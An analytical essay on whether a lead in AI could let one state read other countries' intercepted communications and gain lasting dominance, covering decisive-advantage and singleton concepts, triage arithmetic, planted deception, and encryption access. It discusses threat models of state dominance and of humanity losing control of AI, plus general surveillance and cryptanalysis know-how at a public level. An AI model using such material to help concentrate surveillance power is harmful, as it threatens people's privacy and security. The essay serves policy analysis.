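# Concentration of AI Capability and Geopolitical Dominance: Reading Other Countries' Communications, and the Case for Open Collaboration

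## The argument and the terms it uses

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments have come to treat a lead in AI as a matter of national power. One worry is that such a lead could help a state read other countries' communications. States have long tried to do this, but they can often collect far more calls, emails and data traffic than their analysts can read or hear. An AI system that understands language could remove much of that limit. According to the argument, if one state or organisation alone held the best such system, it could analyse other countries' communications at a scale nobody else could match, and what it learned could give it lasting superiority over them. The usual counter-strategy is open collaboration, which means sharing AI research, models, access or institutions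 across borders so that no single actor has a monopoly.

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Agencies that produce it include the National Security Agency in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. An intercept is a message, call or data stream collected by someone other than its sender or intended recipient. It has content, which is the words themselves, and metadata, which is who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. Analysts cannot look at every intercept, so they sort them to find the few worth their time, a step known as triage.

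A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A single general model can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions. To train one, a developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, and changes those values step by step to improve the outputs. The final values, called the model weights, fit in a file. Anyone with the file and enough compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the file, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

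### Five premises

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much thinking on AI policy starts from the assumption that a large enough AI lead would let its holder dominate the world. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a related complaint about advocates of an AI race between the United States and China. They argue over whether to race, he writes, and leave in the background whether the prize can exist at all and whether anyone could reach it in a useful time. The argument about communications invites the same shortcut. Written out, it has five premises:

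1. A capable AI can make sense of other countries' communications at scale.
2. Its owner can get at their content.
3. Knowing that content yields large gains.
4. Rivals cannot offset those gains in time.
5. One actor can keep the capability to itself.

Premise 1 concerns comprehension, which is made harder by many languages, poor audio, slang, code words, and facts scattered over millions of messages. Access is a separate matter, because skill with language does not help a government read a message whose encryption holds. Premise 3 concerns the value of what a government learns. Knowing the lowest price its counterpart will accept in a trade negotiation can benefit it directly, but it may gain very little from learning of a plan it cannot stop. Premise 4 concerns the response of the other side, which can encrypt more, talk less, plant false messages or build its own AI. Theft, imitation and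 independent discovery are all relevant to premise 5.

If the first three premises are true, the AI leader gets an advantage. Premise 4 is needed to show that the advantage is decisive, and premise 5 to show that it lasts. Refuting premise 5 alone would not show that the capability is harmless, because several states might then hold it and use it against the many that do not.

The conclusion is also less certain than any single premise. If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. For example, a model good enough to understand intercepts may also be good at breaking into networks, which links premises 1 and 2.

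### Advantage, decisive advantage, permanent dominance

The usual name for the strong form of the claim, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014), in the passage that Mateusz quotes, defines it as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The threshold depends on circumstances, and the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since a dominant actor may also have to be safe from attack.

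Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines the related idea of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. The two ideas are linked because an actor with a decisive lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He lists better surveillance among the developments that might make a singleton easier to create, and wider use of cryptography among those that might make certain centralised kinds harder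 to create. Premises 1 and 2 concern these two technologies.

Patell and Guest (2026) give a more recent definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI. They define a state as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. They take the wording from a forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to give a state such an advantage.

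The two definitions differ on whether the advantage must last. Suppose a state has eighteen months in which it could overpower everyone before its rivals catch up. On Bostrom's definition, it holds a decisive strategic advantage whether or not it acts. On Patell and Guest's, it holds one only if it can use those months to make its position permanent. The argument about communications ends in *lasting* superiority, so it fits the stricter definition, which requires a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

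Most advantages fall far short of dominance. Mateusz reminds advocates of the AI race that the United States was more powerful by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet in his view failed in all three. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met outsiders with violence. No modern state has found a morally acceptable way to impose its will on them. He concedes that the example is loose, because nobody has much to gain from contact with the island, but it still shows that a far stronger state may be unable to dictate terms without consequences it finds unacceptable.

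*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence still holds. A "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. A state that could read every foreign ministry's mail might bargain, spy and plan far better than its rivals without coming near a strategic monopoly, because their nuclear weapons would still deter it.

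### Knowledge and capability

A "lead in AI" can mean a lead in knowledge or in capability. Knowledge consists of the methods for training and running models, and the research skill to find better methods. Capability consists of compute, weights, data and staff. Knowledge spreads easily, because a rival can learn a method from a published paper or an engineer who changes employer, while the original owner keeps it too. Chips and power stations, by contrast, have to be bought or built. Weights are part of capability because their holder can use them at once, but they are as easy to copy as a document.

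Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, treated these separately when he assessed China's chances in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He reckoned that better algorithms contribute at least half of AI progress, and that the Western laboratories' lead in them might within a few years be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He thought China could cancel that lead by stealing the algorithms, or skip the training by stealing the weights. He expected the contest over compute to depend on chip production and above all on electricity, where China's record of rapid construction would count in its favour.

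Later work focuses largely on material resources. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists accelerators (specialised chips), electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as points where a country can strengthen itself or weaken an adversary, and cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of weakening an adversary. Compute may also become a substitute for research skill. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a cryptography problem that would ordinarily need half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics. AI agents could test a thousand new algorithms for factorisation (splitting a large number into its prime factors) in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. When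 answers can be checked that cheaply, the agents are worth running even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success.

The distinction matters in practice for reading communications, because every additional million messages takes more compute. A country whose researchers know exactly how a rival's system works may still be unable to run one over a continent's telephone traffic. Open collaboration has the same problem, since a shared method is of limited use to a country without the chips to apply it.

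### Who expects the leader to dominate, and who does not

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the *dominance doctrine* hold that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. They expect AI systems to take over AI research first, so that progress compounds and even a small lead widens. The leader then uses the same systems to develop military technology until it can disable its opponents with little loss to itself. Believers in the *extinction doctrine* largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humanity to lose control of it, in which case no state wins. The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will do much of what people now do, faster and more cheaply, without overturning the existing order of states.

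The map is useful, but the people who drew it have a stake in the debate, since they work at ControlAI and Conjecture and end with a call for urgent international coordination. They admit that many experts hold views from more than one camp, and they cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in their evidence for all three. The replacement camp matters more to the argument about communications than its modest expectations suggest, because an AI that does the work of a million translators and analysts is a clear case of replacement. One can accept premises 1 to 3 in full and still expect roughly the same powers to exist afterwards.

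Aschenbrenner makes the bluntest case for dominance, using the 1991 Gulf War as his model. By his figures, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) could be as decisive, because AI researchers would compress decades of military development into that time. He expects such a lead to prevail even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that sole possession of superintelligence might be overwhelming, and compare it to the Conquistadors' position against the Aztecs. But they argue against openly seeking such a monopoly, because any open bid would provoke rivals to sabotage it. In both works, dominance comes mainly from new weapons, cyberattack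 and faster research. Intercepted communications play a small part, so the conclusion that a lead would be decisive does not automatically extend to reading other countries' communications.

Political leaders have adopted the conclusion but give less of the reasoning. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance committed his government to maintaining AI dominance, according to Amadori and colleagues. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2026) cites an executive order of November 2025 that describes a race for global technological dominance. President Donald Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*,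 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, has presented his country as the champion of sharing. He said in a July 2026 speech that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). These remarks are evidence of what governments want others to believe about the stakes, but they contain no testable mechanism.

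Doubters dispute different steps in the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country equipped with today's systems, but questions whether it would overwhelm a more likely opponent, one whose AI is only slightly behind. The paper also cites Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI advances are rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, went further in 2025 and called the US–China race for dominance largely a fiction that American companies found useful. Patell and Guest argue that a would-be hegemon has to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They add that a rival that merely believes a decisive advantage is coming may strike first to prevent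 it.

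## How an AI would analyse another country's communications

Premise 1 is that a capable AI can make sense of other countries' communications at scale. This involves a chain of tasks, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Models are already useful for transcription, translation and sorting. They are less reliable at working out what a foreign government intends, and an opponent who expects automated analysis can feed it false material.

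Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, divides intelligence work into collecting information for decision-makers who cannot be present and processing it into something they can use. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls information cheap, processing expensive and sense-making "exquisite", defence jargon for rare and costly.

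### Collection, transcription and translation

Intelligence agencies had more material than they could handle long before language models existed. Defense AI Weekly's *How NLP Is Changing Intelligence Analysis* cites a 2010 Washington Post investigation, which reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted and stored 1.7 billion emails, calls and other communications a day. The size of the agency's staff is not public, but Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) puts it at more than 30,000. If 30,000 people did nothing but read intercepts, each would have to read about 57,000 a day, and the volume has grown since 2010. The NGA, the American agency for maps and satellite imagery, also receives more material each day than its analysts can process.

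AI adds less to collection than to the later steps. A cable tap or an antenna records whatever passes, encrypted or not. But the American Civil Liberties Union wrote in a request for NSA records (ACLU, 2024) that agencies may use AI to select new surveillance targets as well as to process intercepted calls and text.

The agency then has to turn speech into text. A linguist needs at least a minute to hear a minute of audio, more if the line is bad, and has to know the language and often the dialect. A speech-recognition model splits the sound into short slices and estimates which words most probably produced them, and a language model translates the result. An agency can run many copies of both models at once, so the number of linguists it employs no longer limits how much audio it can process. A paper for the Aspen Institute (2024) described the CIA as already using AI for transcription,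 translation and triage. The CIA also tested 300 AI projects over a year, in areas that included translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

Some errors will remain, and they can carry into later steps. If a system gets 95 per cent of words right and its errors are independent, it will get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time. Most errors are harmless, but a missing "not" reverses the meaning, and a wrong surname can cause every later step to focus on the wrong person. Unfamiliar material makes this worse. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an article on NSA research, a speaker named Segal warns that an algorithm behaves unpredictably on data unlike its training data, and gives the example of face recognition trained on a narrow range of faces. A rare dialect or a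 radio operator's slang could cause the same problem. Private code words are harder still, because if two smugglers agree that "the wedding" means the shipment, even a perfect translation won't reveal that meaning.

### Finding the few messages that matter

Older triage software selects messages by phone number, address or keyword, and analysts read the results. Keyword searches are fast, but they match words rather than meanings. A search for "bomb" returns film reviews and misses an attack plan that doesn't contain the word. With a language model, an analyst can instead describe in ordinary sentences what they want, and the model can score each message against that description.

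Officials present faster sifting of large volumes of data as one of AI's main attractions. David Imbordino, head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI can get analysts "to the nuggets" faster (ExecutiveBiz). He expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

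Suppose an agency holds one billion messages averaging 100 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens in total. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, one pass through all the messages costs $200,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 2.8 million hours, or roughly 1,500 working years.

The model needs instructions as well as messages. If the agency attached 500 tokens of instructions to every message, the cost would rise to $1.2 million, but putting 100 messages into each request would bring it back down to about $210,000. An agency would also want to run the model on its own secure computers, where it pays for chips and electricity instead of a list price. The list price still gives a rough estimate. At the NSA's reported 2010 volume, with messages of the same length, a year's reading would cost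 about $124 million. Many governments could afford that, so the cost of reading is unlikely to limit this capability to one country.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. If 1,000 of the billion messages matter, and the model catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it returns 990 true finds among about a million false ones. Only about one flagged message in 1,000 matters. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged message matters equal the odds before the search, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at one in a million and the model improves them by a factor of 990. That is excellent performance, but the messages that matter are so rare that almost all the flags are still false. One analyst spending a minute on each flagged message would need about nine working years to check them all.

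A second pass can help, and it can be thorough because it covers only a million messages. Adding 10,000 tokens of background to each, such as the sender's earlier messages, would cost the agency about $20,000. If this pass is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps 980 of the true finds and about 1,000 of the false ones, so roughly half of what remains is real. This requires a hit rate about 1,000 times the false-alarm rate on the same messages that misled the first pass.

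The false alarms are not a random sample of messages. They might include a novelist's draft, friends planning a raid in a video game, or officers rehearsing an exercise. Suppose a tenth of them would mislead any model that had only the same words to go on. About 100,000 would then survive the second pass, and the share of real finds would drop to one in 104. A third pass of the same kind would barely change that figure. Using the same model twice, or two models trained on much the same text, risks this failure. A useful second pass needs information that the first did not have, such as who sent the message, where the phone was, or whether money moved.

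| Search | True finds | False alarms | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over a billion messages | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two passes, independent errors | 980 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Two passes, 1% of false alarms shared | 980 | 11,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Two passes, 10% of false alarms shared | 980 | 101,000 | 1 in 104 |
| One pass over selected officials only | 495 | 1,000 | 1 in 3 |

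The last row shows what happens if the agency already knows whom to read. It assumes that 10,000 foreign officials sent a million of the billion messages, and that half of the important ones are among them. The same model then does far better because important messages are less rare among those it reads, and the pass costs $200. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, gives a physical example. A spy may leave a memory card for a colleague inside a discarded paper cup. A security service can investigate every piece of litter that a suspected intelligence officer drops, but not every piece in a city. Reading everything is most valuable for finding people the agency does not already know to watch, but false alarms are also worst in that search.

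The ten messages the model missed are a problem too. People with the most to hide write the most carefully, so an average hit rate of 99 per cent could hide a much lower rate on the messages the agency most wants. The agency cannot easily check this. Only about one in 100 million of the messages the model passed over matters, so staff who reread a million of them at random would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of finding one. They could plant test messages instead, but these would test the model only on the kinds of concealment that staff had thought of.

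### Linking people and events

A message selected in triage may mean little on its own. "The second delivery is late" becomes useful once an analyst knows who wrote it, what the first delivery was, and that a ship left port the same morning. Analysts have long made such connections using databases and memory, a few networks at a time.

Software can extract names, places and dates from every item in a collection, match mentions of the same person, and store the results as a network that an analyst can search. One million mentions of people form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare individually, so the system first groups mentions with similar names and details and compares only those within the same group. It misses any match between mentions in different groups. A false match can do more damage than a false alarm in triage, because everything the agency later learns about one person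 goes into another person's file.

This step is central to *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (2025), the most direct treatment of premise 1. In it, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues imagine a country of "CIA analysts in a data-center", a large population of AI analysts that combine many kinds of data at once. They think discussion of military AI has concentrated on autonomous weapons and strategic decisions and neglected this possibility. In their view, the capability and cost of a country's frontier models will increasingly determine its military and economic competitiveness, and automated intelligence will be among the first areas where those models give it a geopolitical advantage. They expect multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to fuse satellite imagery, phone-location traces, social media records and written documents into a single system that a user can question.

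The paper has four parts. The first is a preliminary uplift study, an experiment that tests how much AI improves performance on a task. The second classifies the "ground truth" questions, or questions of fact, that such systems will answer. The third presents a high-level model of what determines how capable a country's system is, and the fourth recommends how states can stay competitive.

This work gives limited support to the argument about communications, for two reasons. First, much of the data it names is available without interception, since companies sell satellite images and location traces and much social media is public. An AI leader might therefore gain from automated analysis even if every foreign ministry's encryption held, but rivals can buy much of the same data, which makes exclusive superiority harder to get. Second, the work focuses on ground truth, such as where a missile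 unit is and which company supplied its parts. Those facts already exist, but whether the government will use the unit may still be undecided.

Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who spent six years at the CIA and ran agents in Latin America for part of that time, describes how linking recordings could expose his former colleagues. Suppose hidden cameras record an officer's route to a hiding place, and a week later they record the agent who collects the package. Neither recording looks suspicious by itself. For most of the history of espionage, no service had enough people to search all its footage for such a pattern. AI can search it automatically, even long after the event, so the footage gains value after the service has stored it.

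### Inferring intentions and reporting them

Governments want most of all to know what other governments will do. In April 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025) added that the technology was changing rapidly, and models have improved a great deal since, so this finding is weak evidence about current systems. But better models would solve only part of the problem, because a leader's decision may not appear in any message. The leader may not have decided yet, or may have told only a few people in person. Mulligan lists foreign leaders' intentions among the things technical collection will continue to miss, along with information on computers not connected to any network.

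Models also fabricate answers. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tested four open-weight models on facts about AI in different countries. Their answers about training compute and parameter counts were almost always outside the verified range, though they did well on yes-or-no questions about whether a country had published a national AI strategy. An intelligence officer who asked for the size of an arsenal could likewise get a precise but wrong number. The comparison is limited, since the paper attributes the errors to gaps in what the models had learned in training, and an analyst's system would work from documents.

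The usual way to supply those documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force intelligence office, calls the method exceptionally good at giving quick overviews but asks how anyone could verify that the summaries meet American rules for analysis. Those rules require objectivity, independence from political considerations, and claims that can be traced to their sources. Retrieval makes tracing easier, but someone still has to open the source and check whether it supports the sentence. An agency that skips this check to save time loses its main protection against invented findings.

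*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. It also warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may spread an illusion of understanding when they share their work. Human analysts also produce wrong hypotheses, but a model can produce them much faster and in finished prose, without the hesitations that might have warned a colleague.

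The last step is reporting to a minister, a general or a president. Human staff write reports periodically because they cannot reassess everything every day. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI removes this constraint, because a model can continuously take in new data and update its predictions, leaving analysts more time for other work. But the minister has no more time than before, so more analysis leads to better decisions only if someone selects what she sees and tells her how far to trust it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency GCHQ commissioned a study of this problem, CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which examines how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers without losing rigour or transparency.

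### What agencies say they are doing

ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said his agency wants "access to all the models" on the market and is talking to leading developers. He did not name the models the NSA uses now or say whether any developer has given it an unreleased one. He also said that a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and confirm that the agency is complying with the law. Taken literally, this means people would check every output, so the number of people would again limit how much the agency can use. If they check only the final reports, they will miss most errors in triage and linking.

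The NSA is also reorganising. According to anonymous sources cited in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), its director, General Joshua Rudd, is replacing the existing directorates with five mission centres, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. A former official expects the centres to be fully operational by January 2027. Staff already have a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary", according to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), which relays another outlet's account from former officials. Matishak reports that current and former officials regard the agency's last restructuring on this scale, about a decade ago, as a failure that added confusion, and that the NSA abandoned a later plan.

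The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, and that "AI co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). According to ExecutiveBiz, he described their job as helping to draft and edit judgments, triage material and point out trends, while people do the thinking. That division is hard to maintain in practice, because drafting a judgment and choosing the material behind it are part of the thinking. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, says it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

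ExecutiveBiz reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency is spending 90 days building an AI platform for the whole agency and plans to add agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

These statements are good evidence that agencies take premise 1 seriously and are working on it, but poor evidence of how well their tools perform. Officials made several of them at events where they were also courting suppliers, and none includes a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. An intelligence data strategy for 2023 to 2025, quoted in Defense AI Weekly, admitted that the American agencies were not fielding AI and data tools at the pace and scale they needed. A country can therefore have the best models and still be slow to get them to its analysts.

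### Planted deception and the value of human sources

The scenario so far assumes that the foreign government keeps talking as if nobody were listening. Mulligan imagines one that responds. It makes X phone calls a day that are worth intercepting, and its counterintelligence service uses AI to generate another 10X fake calls that sound like the real ones but contain carefully chosen falsehoods. He thinks this could make signals intelligence useless or even counterproductive.

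His example can be added to the earlier arithmetic by assuming 1,000 real messages that matter and 10,000 planted ones. After two passes with independent errors, the agency has 980 real finds, 1,000 ordinary false alarms and about 9,800 fakes. Most of the fakes get through because their makers designed them to look like what the model is searching for. Only one in twelve of the flagged messages is real. A better model may not help, because a model that is better at recognising important content is also better at finding the fakes.

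Generating ten thousand fake messages of 100 tokens each, a million tokens in total, would cost the deceiver a few dollars, while the agency would spend $200,000 searching the billion messages. Making the fakes believable costs much more. They need to come from plausible phones and accounts with years of ordinary traffic, and they have to agree with satellite images and bank records. The deceiver's own officials also need a way to tell which orders are genuine, and an agency that learned their method could filter out the fakes too. The factor of ten is Mulligan's assumption, and he offers the case as a thought experiment. But even imperfect deception can be useful, because analysts who know that some of the most interesting intercepts are planted have to treat all of them with suspicion.

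Mulligan's remedy is to use human sources. An agent inside the ministry may not know what two officials said on the telephone, but may well know whether they spoke at all, and so can confirm that an intercepted call was real. Mulligan also expects human sources to become more valuable for an economic reason. He argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available, as has already happened with satellite imagery, so a state will find it harder to gain an advantage that way. He compares this with betting on horses, where statistical models made their first users rich in the 1980s. Every serious gambler now has them, and the remaining edge comes from judgement that the models do not capture. If he is right, a lead in automated analysis will lose value as others catch up.

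Mulligan is arguing for his former profession, and his article is more about what case officers should do than what they do now. It also contains the best evidence against relying too readily on human agents. An agent who has lost access, or never had any, can give a language model the names and structure of an office and get back plausible stories to sell. Until recently, forging photographs and documents good enough to support such stories generally required an intelligence service's help, but now anyone can do it with widely available tools.

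AI may also help to identify sources who invent information. Mulligan cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers by their faces with 98 per cent accuracy, though he expects it to do less well outside the laboratory. As in triage, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. If 1 per cent of an agency's sources were lying, and the model were right 98 per cent of the time about both liars and honest people, two out of every three people it flagged as liars would be honest.

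Even a truthful human agent can check far fewer conversations than an AI can analyse. An agent working in one ministry might be able to confirm that a few dozen conversations a week are genuine, out of the thousands that take place there. A government cannot get more agents by adding compute, and recruiting one can take years. Where deception is widespread, the amount of intercepted material a government can safely act on may depend more on how many agents it has inside the other country's offices than on the quality of its AI.

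## Getting access: encryption and intrusion

The earlier cost estimates assumed that the agency already had its billion messages in readable form. Premise 2 is that it can get them in that form. Software now encrypts most internet traffic before it leaves the device, so an agency that taps a cable mostly collects data that neither a linguist nor a language model can read.

### Four routes to readable content

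An agency can collect unencrypted traffic, exploit a weakness in the encryption method, break into a device or program that handles a message, or obtain the message from the company that carries or stores it. A lead in AI helps much more with some of these methods than with others.

Unencrypted traffic is still common outside the web. An ordinary phone call is usually encrypted only between the handset and the mast, so someone inside the operator's network can listen. Encrypted services also leave some metadata visible, since the network needs a destination for each message. AI makes this material more useful but gives an agency no extra access to it, and the supply shrinks as encryption spreads.

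A provider that holds the keys to its customers' messages can hand over the content, willingly or under a legal order. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, and the provider can supply little beyond metadata and any unprotected backups. Access through providers depends more on where the companies are located than on the quality of a country's AI. A state with mediocre models and the world's largest email providers may get more this way than a state with the best model and no such companies.

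However good the encryption, the sender and recipient have to be able to read the message, so an intruder on either device can read it too. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* said that attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography and instead target the software that implements it. Sometimes they don't need a software flaw, because they can trick users into giving up access. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts* (2026) relays a March warning from two American agencies that hackers linked to Russian intelligence were phishing users of messaging apps, including current and former US officials, military personnel and journalists.

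A lead in AI therefore matters most for finding weaknesses in encryption methods and for breaking into devices.

### Public-key encryption and stored traffic

In the simplest kind of encryption, the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message. That key is hard to send safely to a stranger over a network that others can tap. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. The recipient publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the other, which is needed to unscramble it.

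RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with another number, here 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the 7. Factoring 33 is trivial, but the product in 2,048-bit RSA, a common size, has 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number that long. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used family, relies on a different mathematical problem and uses shorter keys.

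Both methods would fail against a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that one could decrypt data protected by many common methods and defeat existing ways of proving identity. No such machine is publicly known. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) noted that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. It also called this a poor guide to the danger, because even conservative estimates leave less than three years between quantum computers overtaking ordinary ones at factoring and being able to break RSA.

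Public-key methods let two devices agree on a secret key, which a faster cipher then uses to scramble the content. They also produce digital signatures, which show that a website or software update is genuine. An eavesdropper can record both the key exchange and the scrambled content. If someone solves the mathematics years later, they can recover the key from the recording and read the content, even if both devices deleted the key long ago. An attacker who wants to forge a signature, however, has to do so while somebody still relies on it, and the forgery doesn't reveal the content of earlier traffic.

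Storing traffic in the hope of reading it later is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The House Republican Policy Committee's *securing the nation against advanced cryptographic attacks* (2026) cites a warning about it from NIST, the American standards body. The NSA says adversaries are already doing it, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes it as a practice of intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere. Text takes up little space. The same billion messages would need about half a terabyte, and several kilobytes of key exchange for each would bring the total to a few terabytes, which fits on a handful of ordinary hard drives. Calls and video need much more room. An agency also cannot triage content it cannot read, so it has to use metadata to decide what to keep.

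Modern systems create a new key for each connection, so an attacker who can break the encryption usually still has to break each key separately to read a whole archive. If an attack cost $1,000 per key, reading a thousand conversations between chosen officials would cost $1 million, and reading a billion conversations would cost $1 trillion. A weakness in encryption therefore allows reading on the scale of premise 1 only if it makes each key very cheap to break, or if the target uses an older system that keeps the same key for years.

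### The disclosures of November and December 2026

Within about a week, rumours spread that encryption had failed, Anthropic published papers on one family of methods, and the American government issued a warning based on other findings that remain secret. Press coverage often conflated the three.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies almost certainly had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells". Mowshowitz thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading that post. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that people on social media falsely claimed RSA had been broken. Others thought an AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. *How to Respond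 Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a proof that P equals NP would threaten encryption only if it led to efficient ways of solving those problems.

On Monday 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids are so hard to solve that NIST has based two post-quantum standards on them, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. An unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method, but only for very large keys. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that at the key sizes in use, the algorithm needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

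A new attack can be faster than an old one in theory but slower in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a key of size n, and the new one takes 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)⁴. For n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both take the same number of steps at n = 65,536, and the new attack is faster for every larger key.

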